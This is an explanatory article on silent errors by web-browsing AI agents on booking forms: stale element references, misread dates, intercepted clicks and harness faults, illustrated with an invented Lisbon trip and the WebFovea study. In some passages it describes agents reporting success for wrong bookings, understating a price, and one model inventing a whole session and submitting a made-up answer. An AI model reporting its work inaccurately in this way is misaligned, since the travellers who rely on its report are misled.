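# Errors by web-browsing agents on booking forms: wrong dates, stale pages and wrong totals

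## How an agent fills in a booking form

A browsing agent is a language model with software that lets it read and operate web pages. Someone types a request in ordinary words, and the agent opens the site, fills in the fields, presses the buttons and reports back. The hotel or airline doesn't need to take part, because the agent uses the same pages as any customer. Browser Use, which makes the open-source browser agent with the most stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1.6 million agent runs on its hosted service in the thirty days to 16 October 2026. Those runs covered all kinds of tasks, but booking is a standard one, and the company's showpiece is an agent that finds and books a free slot for a driving test.

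An agent can get a booking wrong without any sign of an error on the screen. It may book a different day from the one requested, act on a page that has changed since it last looked, or report a cost that leaves out most of the price. In all three cases, the site can accept the booking and the agent can report success.

One invented example, with round prices to keep the arithmetic simple, can illustrate wrong dates, stale pages and wrong totals. Two people want to stay in Lisbon from 5 to 8 March 2027 and spend no more than €700 on the stay. The room costs €180 a night, or €540 for three nights. The host adds €60 for cleaning. The city charges €4 per person per night, or €24 for two people over three nights. The total is €624, which is €76 under budget. The agent also has to book the travellers a one-way flight on 5 March.

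### The loop

The model reads and acts on a web page only through a second piece of software, the harness, which connects it to the browser. The harness describes the page to the model in text or images, the model returns an instruction, and the harness turns that instruction into clicks and keystrokes.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that these systems share. The agent observes the page, chooses an action given the goal, applies the action to the live page and observes the result. The cycle ends when the agent completes the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop. In the paper's notation, the page at step *t* is in state *s*<sub>t</sub>, the agent receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub> = *O*(*s*<sub>t</sub>), and it picks an action *a*<sub>t</sub> given *o*<sub>t</sub> and the goal *g*. The action depends on *s*<sub>t</sub> only through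 *o*<sub>t</sub>, so anything that the observation left out, or that changed after it, does not affect the choice.

That observation, a description or picture of the page at one moment, is usually called a snapshot. For the Lisbon stay, the first snapshot might contain a destination box, two date fields, a guest counter and a search button. The model chooses to click the arrival field. A calendar opens, the harness takes a new snapshot that includes it, and the model picks a day. The process repeats through the list of rooms, the guests' names and the payment page.

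In each round, the model has to read the snapshot and reason about it, which takes seconds and sometimes longer, according to Jiang and colleagues. The page keeps running during this time, and browsers offer no standard way for an outside program to freeze it.

### What the model receives

A harness can show a page to a model as text from the DOM, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot, and many harnesses combine them.

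The DOM (document object model) is the browser's live tree of page elements, which scripts can change at any time. It holds each field's type, identifier and other attributes, along with a lot of material that visitors never see. On a commercial site that is far too much text to send to the model at every step, so harnesses trim it. Browser-act's *Designed for Agents*, the documentation of one such tool, shows the trimmed version as a short list with one numbered line per element, such as 1 for a login form and 2 for the email box inside it.

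The accessibility tree is the browser's simplified list of the elements on a page, with their roles, names and states. Browsers build it for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, and it suits language models for similar reasons. Stagehand, another automation library, gives the model this tree and keeps a map from its entries back to the elements on the page. The tree's usefulness depends on how well the site labels its elements. If the days in a calendar are labelled only with their number, the model receives a "5" and has to work out the month from somewhere else.

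Here is how part of the Lisbon page might look in a snapshot of this kind (again constructed):

```
[12] textbox  "Check-in"   value "2027-03-05"
[13] textbox  "Check-out"  value "2027-03-08"
[14] button   "2 guests"
[27] text     "from €180 per night"
[41] button   "Reserve"
```

A screenshot preserves the page's layout, so it shows when a cookie banner covers the "Reserve" button, whereas a text snapshot may list the button as though nothing covered it. But the model has to find buttons and fields in the image, read small print from pixels, and scroll to see anything below the edge of the window. Agents can still do well with screenshots. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft models trained to work from pixels, one of which completes 72.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Other developers favour text. A November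 2026 change to the instructions for agent-browser (2026), a command-line tool, limits agents to taking screenshots on request or for content that the DOM cannot represent.

### How the model points at things

The numbers in brackets in the snapshot above are element indices. An element index is a number or short reference that a harness gives an element in a snapshot. The model can then answer "click 41", and the harness looks up which button that was. An agent that works from screenshots more often gives coordinates, and the harness clicks whatever is at that spot. An index may refer to a button that the page has since replaced, and a click at given coordinates may land on the wrong element if the layout has shifted.

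The third option is for the model to write code, and much of the field moved to this approach during 2026. Browser Use is the clearest case because it was long the best-known index-based tool. AI Agent Index's *Browser Use*, an entry in MIT's 2025 survey of agents, recorded that the tool presented websites to the model as DOM text. On the command line at that time, `state` listed the clickable elements, and `click 5` clicked the element with index 5.

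In version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model instead writes one block of Python at each step, according to Browser Use. The library runs it against the browser and returns the output to the model. The code can call a few ready-made helper functions or send raw commands over the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which programs control the Chrome browser. Version 1.0 also removes the old commands from the command line, where `state` and `click` now only print what replaced them, according to Browser Use's documentation.

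The company's co-founder, Gregor Zunic, had explained the reasoning earlier in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*. The first version of the software contained thousands of lines of code for extracting elements, numbering them and wrapping clicks. Zunic argues that every such helper is a designer's guess about what the model needs, and a constraint that a capable model then has to work around. Because models were trained on a great deal of text about the DevTools Protocol, he thinks it is better to give them direct access to it and let them write whatever is missing. In one case, the developers had forgotten to supply a function for uploading files, and the agent wrote one in the middle of a task and carried on. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK improves browser automation, code execution, and recovery* (2026) announced a similar change in June. Cloudflare's agents, which previously chose from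 a fixed list of actions, now write code against the same protocol.

A model that controls the browser by writing code must still specify which element to act on. Nous Research, whose Hermes Agent uses Browser Use to control its browser, lists helpers that type into a field found by a selector (a pattern such as `#checkin` that picks out an element), click at a pair of coordinates, or run JavaScript in the page. Some code still identifies elements by number. The library's package description, *browser-use 1.0.8* (Zunic, 2026), includes the call `bu.click(41)` in its sample and mentions an "ultrafast" mode that acts on identifiers from the accessibility tree. Index errors are therefore still relevant to current software, though to less of it than a year ago.

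In October 2026, Browser Use tested whether the newer method makes agents more accurate (*browser-harness 0.1.14*, 2026). One model attempted 100 difficult browser tasks with each of four tools, using identical cloud browsers and the same automated judge.

| Tool | Mean score (0–100) | Median input per task (tokens) | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Harness (the model writes code) | 60.4 | 2.1 million | 9.0 min |
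| Playwright MCP | 60.0 | 4.4 million | 8.3 min |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 61.0 | 6.7 million | 8.7 min |
| agent-browser | 56.3 | 3.3 million | 11.2 min |

Chance could explain all of the differences in score from Browser Harness. The code-writing tool read much less text to get the same result, but there is no sign that it made fewer mistakes. A vendor testing its own product is normally a reason for suspicion, but less so here because the product did not win. The test used one model and one run per task, and it did not single out bookings.

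A site could also reduce the agent's guesswork by offering it structured tools to call. *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (Chrome for Developers, 2026) describes WebMCP, an interface for this purpose that Chrome was still testing in May 2026. A hotel might use it to expose a booking function that takes an arrival date and a departure date. On an ordinary booking page, the agent has to fill in the form itself.

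### What lies behind the form

On many booking sites, the page's scripts store a field's value separately from the text shown in its box. They update the stored value when they detect typing or a click in the calendar. If a program writes "5 March" into the box in a way the scripts don't detect, the stored value remains the default, for example tomorrow's date. The box and any screenshot of it show 5 March, but the page sends tomorrow's date to the server.

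Before it has the travellers' dates, the site can show only a starting price, such as "from €180". Once the dates and the number of guests are filled in, the page requests a rate from the server and displays it when it arrives, perhaps a second or more later. Some charges may not appear until a later page. The figures can also change after they appear. Jiang and colleagues point out that prices and availability notices may refresh through network requests or on a timer, while the element that contains them stays in place. An agent that checks only whether the "Reserve" button is still there will miss these changes.

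Many sites also hold a room or seat for a limited time after the customer selects it, so nobody else can buy it while the customer enters names and card numbers. When the hold expires on the server, the page may look much the same. Jiang and colleagues put expiring sessions and one-time codes in a separate category because expiry affects whether the next step is valid but changes little on the page. The median times in the comparison above ranged from 8 to 11 minutes. Those tasks were harder than most bookings, but an agent working at that pace could easily take longer than a ten-minute hold allows.

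The final step is the commit step, which creates the booking or the payment and may be hard to undo. The browser sends the server a request with the arrival date, the departure date, the number of guests, a code for the room and the payment details. The server runs its own checks, regardless of what the page displayed. It typically checks that the departure falls after the arrival, the room is still free, any hold has not expired and the card works. The server rejects the request if any check fails and otherwise creates the booking.

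These checks establish only that a booking is possible. The travellers gave their request to the agent, and the server has no copy of it, so the server cannot check that the booking is the one they wanted. An airline's server will accept a valid booking for 3 May even if the travellers asked for 5 March.

### Visible failures and silent errors

A failure is visible when it stops the process and produces an error message, as when a server refuses a booking or a harness cannot find a button. For example, the Browser Use library before version 1.0 could record a successful run and replay the same clicks with new names and addresses, without calling the model at each step. If the page had changed, the replay halted with an error at the first step it could not match. The error alerted the user to the problem, but the earlier steps had already run, so Browser Use advised checking whether the form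 had been submitted before trying again.

A silent error is a wrong result that raises no error message and that the agent reports as success. All three kinds described at the start could occur in the Lisbon trip.

When booking a flight, the agent types 05/03/2027, meaning 5 March, into a field that expects the month before the day, and the airline sells the travellers a seat on 3 May. A hotel form might expose this mistake, because the arrival and departure dates have to be consistent. A one-way flight form has no second date to check the first against.

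The second error happens in the list of rooms. The agent finds the €180 room and decides to click the button beside it. While the model is still generating its response, new rates load and the page sorts the list again, so the click lands on the room that is now in that position. The confirmation page shows the right dates and number of guests but the wrong room.

In the third case the agent books the right room but tells the travellers that the stay costs €180, which is the nightly rate shown in large type at the top of the page. The full charge is €624, so the agent has left out €444, or 71% of the price. The €700 spending limit does not prevent this error, because the nightly rate, the €540 for the room alone and the full €624 are all below it, and the booking passes whichever figure the agent checks.

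Nobody has published a count of how often these errors happen in real bookings, but figures from Browser Use's hosted service show that agents can finish a task without getting it right. Of its 1.6 million runs, 95.2% completed, meaning that the agent finished and returned a result. Another 2.3% failed with an error, and users or programs cancelled the rest. Some customers also had a language model judge their runs against the task, and it passed 64% of those 13,807 runs. The company stresses that this figure does not describe the whole service, because customers chose which runs to submit and could set their own criteria. A rejected run is not necessarily a silent error either, because an agent that correctly reports that the hotel was full has also failed to book a room. Still, the judge rejected about a third of the runs it examined, while only 2.3% of all runs ended in an error, and visible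 failures seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Since version 1.0, the open-source library has run a judge of this kind by default. According to Zunic, after each run the same model receives a record of the steps and usually the last few screenshots and the final page. The judge can then catch an agent that reports €180 when the confirmation page shows €624. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that doesn't show on any page the agent saw.

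Developers can check bookings more reliably on sites they control, because they can inspect the database. To produce training data, Awadallah and colleagues built working imitations of six kinds of website, including scheduling sites and marketplaces, and compared each site's database before and after the agent's run. A second language model then judged whether the changed rows were the ones the task required. An appointment booked for the wrong day appears as a wrong date in the database, whatever the screen displayed. Travellers booking a real hotel room cannot inspect the hotel's database, and neither can their agent, so they have to rely on the pages, the agent's report and possibly a confirmation email, which helps only if someone reads it in time.

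## Choosing the right field and making the action land

When a model answers "click 41", the number refers to a list that the harness made several seconds earlier. The page may have redrawn since then, so the harness has to check whether 41 still refers to the same button. Current tools do this in quite different ways. Even when the harness identifies the right button, the click can fail to reach it.

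### The life of an element index

At the start of each step, the harness searches the page for elements that a visitor could click or type in. It numbers them for the model and keeps a map from each number to the browser's own record of the element. In the 0.x versions of Browser Use, this map is a Python dictionary called `selector_map`. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents (listed as Chrome DevTools MCP in the comparison above) builds a similar map for every snapshot, as the code in Glama's *take snapshot* shows.

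When the model returns its answer, the harness uses this map to get the element's current position from the browser, then clicks the middle of the element. The map has to stay in memory while the model generates its answer, and one of Browser Use's tests, *test browser session element cache*, checks that it does.

Many sites use frameworks such as React, which redraw part of the page whenever its data changes. A redraw may either replace the existing elements or change the text inside them. Visitors can't tell which happened, but the difference matters to a harness that holds a reference to one of those elements.

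### A calendar that changes month

Suppose the travellers make their request on 1 December 2026, and the airline's calendar opens at December with a button for each of the coming months. The snapshot includes these lines (an invented example, like the rest of the Lisbon trip):

```
[47] button "March"
[51] button "1"
[55] button "5"
```

From this one snapshot, the model plans to click 47 to go to March and then 55 to choose the 5th. The first click switches the calendar to March, and a "Back to today" button appears above the days. The second click can now have four outcomes.

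| What the site does with the day cells | What the harness does with 55 | Date chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them and creates new ones | Looks for the old element and finds nothing | None (error) |
| Deletes them and creates new ones | Searches for a button named "5" | 5 March |
| Keeps them and changes the text | Clicks the old element | 6 March |
| Either | Renumbers the page, then looks up 55 in the new list | 4 March |

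The agent gets 6 March because that date in 2027 occupies the same calendar cell as 5 December 2026, the Saturday in the top row. It gets 4 March because "Back to today" has taken number 51, so the number assigned to each day is now one higher. Neither click raises an error.

The error in the top row is the least serious of the failures. Playwright's *Snapshots*, the documentation of Microsoft's browser tools for agents, describes a reference as valid until the page changes. After that, the tool rejects the click and returns an instruction to capture a new snapshot, which takes one more round. Programmers who write automated tests for websites have dealt with the same error for years, and Salesforce's *Handle Stale Elements* advises them to wait until the old content has gone and then find the element again. But these programmers know what the element is for and can write a suitable search,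 whereas a harness has only what it stored when it numbered the page.

The same number can refer to different elements in different snapshots. *Snapshot refs*, a guide written for agent-browser and kept in its offshoot chrome-use, gives an example in which `@e1` is the "Next" button in one snapshot and the heading "Page 2" in the next. The guide therefore tells agents to take a new snapshot after every navigation and whenever a menu opens or the content changes.

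The developer of that offshoot ran into the reused-element problem on the social network X. As *Commit Graph* (leeguooooo, 2026) explains, the snapshot listed an "Add post" button next to one labelled "Post all". Before the click, React redrew the page and relabelled the "Add post" element "Post all". The element was still valid and in a sensible position, so the harness clicked it, and the site published the whole thread when the agent had only meant to add a draft. On a booking page, an "Add guest" button could turn into "Reserve" in the same way.

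After a full page load, Chrome may also reuse an identifier from the old page for an element on the new one. chrome-relay is a tool that lets an agent share a person's browser, and its *Refs* reports that an old reference "successfully" clicked a random link on the new page. The tool now discards all of a tab's references when the tab loads a new page. Another tool, native-devtools-mcp, keeps a counter that goes up with each navigation, reload or change of tab, and compares it with the count stored in the snapshot. This catches a reload even if the address stays the same, but it wouldn't catch a change of month in the calendar, which involves no navigation.

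### Finding the element again

When an element has vanished, a harness can look for its replacement. ctate's *fix*, a March 2026 change to agent-browser's code, added such a search. Previously, a click on a deleted element failed with the message that the browser could not compute its position. Now the tool rereads the accessibility tree and takes the element with the same role, name and position among the matches. If the original was the second button named "5", it looks for the second button named "5". The accompanying test uses a page where one button deletes another called "Target" and builds a new copy, then checks that the agent's old reference to "Target" works on the copy.

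This repair makes sense when the page has only redrawn a "Reserve" button. *element references*, the documentation for a browser server that stores references in the same form, lists surviving redraws as one of their advantages. Calendars are harder because the names of the days repeat.

The hotel form for the Lisbon stay has a calendar that shows February and March side by side. The agent plans to click 5 March and then 8 March, each of which is the second button with its number on the screen. After the first click, the calendar moves March to the left and shows April on the right, as some calendars do. The second button named "8" is now 8 April. If the site has rebuilt the cells, an agent that searches by role, name and position will click that button and select a stay of 34 nights instead of three. At €180 a night, the room alone would cost €6,120, so the budget check should catch this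 error, but it would not catch a slip from 8 March to 9 March.

In June 2026, leeguooooo added a more cautious method to chrome-use. It scores every candidate on its role, name, properties and surroundings, and accepts the best one only if it scores at least 0.70 and leads the runner-up by at least 0.15. If two buttons look alike, the tool selects neither. However, when an element has vanished, the scoring runs only if the ordinary search by role, name and position fails. In the hotel calendar, that search returns the wrong element instead of failing, so the scoring never runs.

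Site owners could remove most of this ambiguity by naming each calendar cell with its full date, such as "Monday 8 March 2027". The search would then find either the right day or nothing.

### What current tools do

The main tools handle a changed page as follows.

| Tool | What the model passes | What happens after the page changes |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use 0.x | A number, such as 5 | New numbers at the next step |
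| Chrome DevTools for agents | An identifier from the snapshot | If the element is missing, the agent should take a new snapshot |
| Playwright's tools | A reference such as e5, or a selector | An old reference produces an error |
| agent-browser | A reference such as @e5 | The tool searches by role, name and position |
| chrome-use | The same | The tool also compares role and name before it acts |
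| chrome-relay | A reference such as @e12 | The tool searches by role, name and position, and reports that it did |

A tool's official advice can be stricter than its code. agent-browser's *Snapshots* tells agents that any change to the page invalidates their references, although the tool has tried to recover them since March. Old references will therefore often still work for an agent that ignores the advice, which may make the occasional wrong click harder to trace. When chrome-relay recovers a reference, it at least marks the result as "healed", which gives the model a reason to check it.

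Playwright and Chrome DevTools also differ in how soon they give the model a new snapshot. Most of Playwright's tools attach one to the result of each action. *chrome-devtools*, a guide for agents that use Chrome DevTools, recommends omitting the snapshot after clicks and typing unless the agent needs it, because snapshots are long and the model has to read them. This saves money on a static form, but the agent needs the new snapshot when it uses a calendar.

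According to Truffle, in *Durable identity is converging. The handle isn't*, Browser Use 0.x computed a fingerprint for each element that stayed the same when the page changed its styling. The library used the fingerprint only for its own comparisons, and the model still received new element numbers at every step. Truffle, who develops a competing tool called anchortree, argues that the model should hold the durable identifier itself and be told after each change whether the element is unchanged, rebuilt or new. Truffle reported seven benchmark tasks, and anchortree passed all of them with no model calls to find elements again, but seven tasks chosen by the developer are weak evidence. A better fingerprint also can't by itself ensure that the agent picks the right date in a calendar, because the cell that held 5 December may be the same element that now holds 5 March.

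According to Zunic, in the newer, code-writing versions of Browser Use, the mode that acts on accessibility-tree identifiers is the default only on two of the company's faster models. Code doesn't prevent the calendar error if the model writes the clicks on "March" and on the day in one block, because the whole block runs before the model receives a new view of the page. Agents that use references can have the same problem when they batch actions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, gained batches of browser actions in March 2026 through *fix(browser): normalize batch act dispatch for selector and batch support*. Batches are quick and suit a form with fixed fields for name, email and telephone number. For the calendar, it is safer to end the batch after the click on "March", take a new snapshot and then choose the day. A model that writes code can also include a step that reads the month and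 the day's full label before the click.

### False alarms

chrome-use now compares an element's role and name with the snapshot before it clicks or types. If "Add post" has become "Post all", it stops and reports both names. The check takes 5 to 20 milliseconds, which is nothing beside the seconds that the model needs, so it may seem odd that every tool doesn't do this. One reason is that a check can reject good references as well as bad ones.

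In 2026, the built-in browser of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, wrongly reported element references as stale. In version 2.4.37, every attempt to click or hover failed with this error, even on a static page with a single button and immediately after a snapshot. A user reported the fault on the company's forum as *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*. The tool for filling in fields accepted the same references, so the page had not changed and the fault lay in the click tool. Cursor's representative agreed that this was a strong sign. Taking a new snapshot, the standard remedy, did not help, and an agent that followed the advice in the error message could have repeated the cycle indefinitely. The model Claude found the bug while testing a web application and could not finish its tests with the built-in browser.

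A check by name can also raise a false alarm even when it works as intended. Suppose a hotel's button reads "Reserve" in the snapshot and "Reserve for €540" a second later, once the rate has loaded. The button is the same, but the agent stops because the name no longer matches. Stopping is defensible here, since the agent ought to see the price before it commits. But the check would fail at every attempt if the button's label contained a countdown.

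Developers respond to false alarms by offering ways round the check. In *fix*, a later change to chrome-use, the error message suggests that agents on constantly changing pages click through their own JavaScript, which doesn't use references, and it names a setting that turns the check off as a last resort. An agent that clicks through JavaScript avoids the false alarms but also loses the comparison of names. The tool can also skip the check when the browser is slow. After a user complained that a single click could hang for more than five minutes, leeguooooo limited the comparison to one second, after which the tool clicks even if the browser hasn't responded. A booking page that is loading new rates may well respond slowly, and its buttons are also likely to change.

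An agent that receives no element references may invent them. A Cursor user posted a transcript in *Browser automation not working* in which the snapshots reached the model without references, and the agent tried guesses such as "ref-0" and "ref-1" on a login form. These guesses failed visibly. A wrong guess is less likely to fail visibly in a harness that uses plain numbers, because a guessed 5 probably matches an element on the page.

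### Names that mislead

Even when the harness has a fresh reference, the model can choose the wrong button because the button's name is misleading. On Google Flights, the button that closes the calendar shows the word "Done", but its accessible label has also mentioned searching for flights. A person sees "Done" and then presses the separate "Search" button. A model that reads the accessibility tree may mistake the calendar's button for the one that starts the search. After pressing it and closing the calendar, the model may treat any fares on the page as fares for the new dates.

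Searching the snapshot for a word doesn't help much with this. Playwright's search tool ignores case and matches parts of a name, so "search" would return both buttons. It also returns a few lines of context, which should show that one of them is inside the calendar. A screenshot would show the plain word "Done", but it may show only a small arrow where the accessibility tree has "Next month". Neither view is reliably better, but an agent that has both can notice when they differ.

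The agent can also test its interpretation against the result. If pressing "Done" started a search, the page should load a list of flights for the chosen date. The calendar closing is not enough to confirm that a search started.

### Clicks that land on something else

Even when a harness finds the right element, something may be covering it. While looking into another wrong click on X, leeguooooo found that the site had placed an invisible layer over the whole window after the snapshot but before the click. The coordinates were correct, but the layer received the click. X treated it as a click outside the dialog box, closed the box and went to the home page. A cookie banner or a sign-up offer on a hotel site could intercept a click in the same way.

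chrome-use and chrome-relay now ask the browser which element is on top at the intended point. If it is an unrelated one, they refuse to click and name it. Since many such layers disappear within a fraction of a second, chrome-use by default tries three more times, 200 milliseconds apart, before it reports an error. chrome-relay skips the test when it fills in a text box, because it writes to the box directly and doesn't need the mouse to reach it.

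Agents that work from screenshots have no element to compare with the one at the click point, so they rely on the harness to convert their coordinates correctly. Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* offers clicking by coordinates only as an experimental option and warns that it usually requires a model trained to locate things accurately in images. But in autumn 2026, a study of a screenshot-based agent found that an accurate model is not enough.

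### WebFovea

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge, a contest in which agents look up facts on live websites. Each of the 100 hidden tasks gives a question and a starting page. The agent must operate the site's menus, filters and charts, and return one answer, which is marked right or wrong. Han entered four versions with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed only the harness. The official score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 out of 100.

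Han divides each step into four stages. The harness parses the model's reply, executes the intended action on the page, reports what happened (feedback) and shows the model what it needs for its next decision (observation). A fault at any stage can look like poor reasoning by the model. For example, the model may seem to click on empty space or retype the same text for no reason, when in fact its instructions never reached the page.

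The worst fault was in execution. The harness sent screenshots of 1920 × 1080 pixels, but the model's API shrank them to about 1440 × 810 before the model received them. The model gave accurate coordinates for the smaller image, and the harness used them unchanged on the full-sized page. Every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. For example, if a button was at (1200, 600) on the page, the harness clicked at (900, 450), its position in the smaller image. In a calendar with 50-pixel-square cells, that error would move the click six columns to the left and three rows up, selecting 1 March instead of 28 March.

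Han noticed that none of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run had landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. A test image with six markers at known positions confirmed the cause: the model was giving coordinates for a shrunken screenshot, and they weren't being scaled back up to the real page. The new harness shrinks each screenshot itself and multiplies the model's coordinates by the ratio of the page size to the image size, which is 4/3 here. On one real page, the agent's clicks then landed within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels.

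The version with this correction solved 20 of 24 practice tasks, including all 8 that the earlier version had solved. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new version contained other changes too, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinates, which seems reasonable given how many tasks the earlier version had got stuck on in loops of missed clicks. The earlier version also had an unfair advantage, because it could go straight to web addresses of its choice and the new one could not.

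Several other execution faults would matter on a booking form. In one task the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up. The browser draws a native dropdown's list outside the page, so the list never appeared in the screenshot. Han added an action that sets the option directly. It tries an exact match first, then a match after tidying the spelling ("Vietnam" for "Viet Nam"), then any option that contains the text. The last rule could select the wrong country on a passport form, because "Korea" is part of the official names of both North and South Korea. Typing was also unreliable, because keystrokes go to whichever box has the focus, and a near miss when clicking can leave the focus elsewhere. A new `fill` action selects the box, clears it, types the text and reads the value back. It also converts dates for native date fields. According to the model's instructions, a line break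 at the end of its text would press Enter, but the harness had never done this. The model had relied on it in 79 of its 356 typing actions.

Parsing faults were rarer but damaging. In 15 of 305 attempts, the model included an internal end-of-turn marker in its reply, and the harness typed it into the page. One statistics site searched for that literal string and found nothing. The model identified the problem, but its earlier replies were part of its input, so it kept producing the marker until it had used all 40 steps. In another case, the model wrote an entire imaginary session in one reply, including the site's responses, and the harness submitted the invented answer. The corrected harness keeps only the first action of each reply.

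To give the model feedback, Han's harness compares the page before and after each action by its address, title, number of elements, length of text, scroll position and focus. At first it checked only the main page and ignored iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages. After a successful click inside an iframe, the harness reported no change and the model abandoned the right approach. Card fields are often in iframes, so the same false report during payment could lead an agent to press the button again. The comparison also missed text replaced by other text of the same length, so it would miss a change from "5 March" to "6 March". Han added a check of the text itself, but only for hovering and for clicks on charts and similar graphics.

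At the observation stage, the model lacked the information it needed. For example, some values appeared only when the mouse hovered over a chart. Once the agent could hover and its coordinates were corrected, it solved four of five tasks that depended on such values, up from none. Text-based tools can miss information too. According to chrome-use's guide, its snapshots leave out, without warning, iframes from other sites that block access, and these could include a payment form.

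The first official entry already included the coordinate correction and the dropdown action, so the rise from 31.0 to 57.0 does not measure the effect of either. Later entries made many changes at once, including removing stray markers, adding the `fill` action, making clicks work inside iframes and setting a limit of 80 steps. Some of the gain came from finishing more tasks in the time allowed rather than from greater accuracy. The first entry finished 79 of the 100 tasks and the second finished 97, and Han estimates that this difference explains about seven of the ten points between them. Each score comes from a single run on live sites, which change from day to day. All the results are for one model, and a different programming interface might not have shrunk the image.

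The tasks were also searches for information, where a misplaced click usually wastes a step. On a booking form, a misplaced click can change the order, and the study did not measure how often that happens. Still, the faults are in clicking, typing and choosing from lists, which a booking agent has to do on every form.

Ten of Han's tasks had ended in loops, with the model repeating an action that did nothing. Han made the harness tell the model each time that the page had not changed. The model acknowledged these notes in its written reasoning but repeated the action anyway, and all ten tasks still failed after the same total of 400 steps. Han therefore set fixed limits on how often the model could use certain actions, and the harness rejects any further attempt with an explanation. A booking harness that reads back 6 March instead of 5 March could likewise block "Reserve" until the field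 is right, rather than rely on the model to act on a warning.

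## Entering the date that was asked for

An agent can click the right field and still book the wrong day, because a date changes form several times between the travellers' request and the site's server. Here are the steps by which their flight to Lisbon could end up on 3 May:

| Stage | Form of the date |
|---|---|
| The travellers' words | "the 5th of March" |
| The model's calendar date | 5 March 2027 |
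| The text typed into the field | 05/03/2027 |
| The result from the site's parser | 3 May 2027 |
| The stored value | 2027-05-03 |
| The booking on the server | 3 May 2027 |

The parser, the part of the program that turns text into a date, reads the month first, as Americans do. Every later stage handles 3 May correctly. The program stores the date in ISO format, year-month-day, so the order is unambiguous.

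A model can know the right date and still fail to enter it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FormFactory*, tested six models on simulated web forms. Five of them gave the right date for 92.1% to 99.7% of the date fields, but all six scored 0% for clicking on those fields. The researchers counted a date as right if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if it never reached the form. Models have since become much better at clicking, so errors in which a date changes once it is in the field are now more relevant.

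### Which day the travellers mean

The travellers might not give a full date. On Tuesday 1 December 2026, "this Friday" is 4 December, but "next Friday" could be 4 or 11 December, depending on the speaker. *PACE* (2026), a study of hidden conflicts in people's requests, has rules for converting such phrases to calendar dates, which count from a fixed reference date and use the most natural meaning for an ordinary speaker. Under these rules, a booking that falls in the past is invalid. The rules are meant to weed out faulty test questions, but a booking agent could follow the same procedure. They don't settle "next Friday", because both meanings are natural, so the agent should reply with a full date before it searches.

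The same applies when the request contradicts itself. If the travellers had asked for "Thursday 5 March", either the weekday or the date would be wrong, since 5 March 2027 is a Friday. They may have looked at a 2026 calendar, where 5 March is a Thursday, but only they know whether they meant the weekday or the date.

A missing year is usually easier to infer. In December 2026, a flight on "5 March" has to be in 2027, but software that fills in the current year would choose March 2026. *PRIMETIME* (2025) found that chrono-node, a software library that extracts dates from text, uses the current year when it can't confidently find one. In January 2027 the same rule would give the right answer, so a developer who tested it then would see nothing wrong.

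"Today" depends on which clock the agent uses. At 5 p.m. on 4 March in Los Angeles, it is 1 a.m. on 5 March in UTC, the standard time that many servers use. If someone in Los Angeles asks for a room "tonight", an agent using UTC could book the following night. The harness can prevent this by giving the model the traveller's local date, time and time zone with the request.

The site's current date may also differ from the user's. Whitmer (2020), in *Can’t always choose the current day*, described a campground whose booking calendar refused same-day bookings one night but accepted them the next morning. Whitmer suspected the check-in time setting. A server clock set to a time zone further east would produce the same pattern, because its date changes while it is still evening at the campground. An agent that finds today unavailable should report this rather than choose tomorrow as the nearest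 free date.

A long flight can land on a different date from the one it left on. A plane that leaves Los Angeles for Tokyo on 5 March normally lands on 6 March, so the hotel booking should start on 6 March.

Models can get this kind of arithmetic wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests them on clock changes, unusual time zones, the date line, week numbers and working days. GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% of its 500 naturally worded questions exactly right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 57.8%. Both are small models, and most of the questions are harder than counting three nights from 5 March, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best agents of late 2026 would do.

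In the same study, when the researchers spelled out the required answer format to the model Phi-4, well-formed answers to the computer-generated questions rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. Both figures rose on the naturally worded questions. Telling a model to write ISO dates makes its dates unambiguous, but they can still be wrong. An agent that can run code does better to calculate dates with a calendar library.

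### Native date fields

A native date field is supplied by the browser itself. It appears in the page's code as `<input type="date">`, so an agent with access to the DOM can recognise it. MDN's *&lt;input type="date"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, explains that the browser's language settings determine how the date looks on the screen, while the value behind it is always an ISO date. For 5 March 2027, a browser set to British English displays 05/03/2027 and one set to American English displays 03/05/2027, but both hold 2027-03-05 and send that to the server.

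The correct method is to set the value directly in ISO form, then read it back and compare it with the intended date. Playwright's `fill` command accepts an ISO date for these fields, and Han's harness converts dates to ISO before filling them in. This check, called read-back, works well here because the value has only one possible order. If the intended date was 2027-03-05 and the field returns 2027-05-03, the day and month have been swapped.

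The typical error is to type the date as a person would. The keystrokes go into the displayed date, and the order of the day and month there depends on the browser. In *Fixing date input in Dusk*, MikeHopley published a workaround for a testing tool that couldn't fill in date fields. It rearranges the ISO date so that the tool types the day, month and year without hyphens. MikeHopley warns that this suits a British browser and needs changing for an American one. Typing 05032027 enters 5 March in a British browser and 3 May in an American one.

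A screenshot does not reveal this mistake. A browser with American settings shows 05/03/2027 as the agent typed it, and the model may well read that as 5 March, although the browser has recorded 3 May. An agent in a rented cloud browser can't assume that the browser has the traveller's settings, so it should compare the field's stored value, not the screenshot, with the requested date.

Site owners can set an earliest and a latest date for the field. If the airline sells tickets only until the end of April, the browser will refuse to submit 3 May. Owners can also allow only certain days, such as Saturdays for a holiday cottage that rents by the week. According to MDN, browsers may then round an unsuitable date to the nearest valid one. A request for Friday 5 March could turn into Saturday 6 March, which is another reason to read the value back after setting it.

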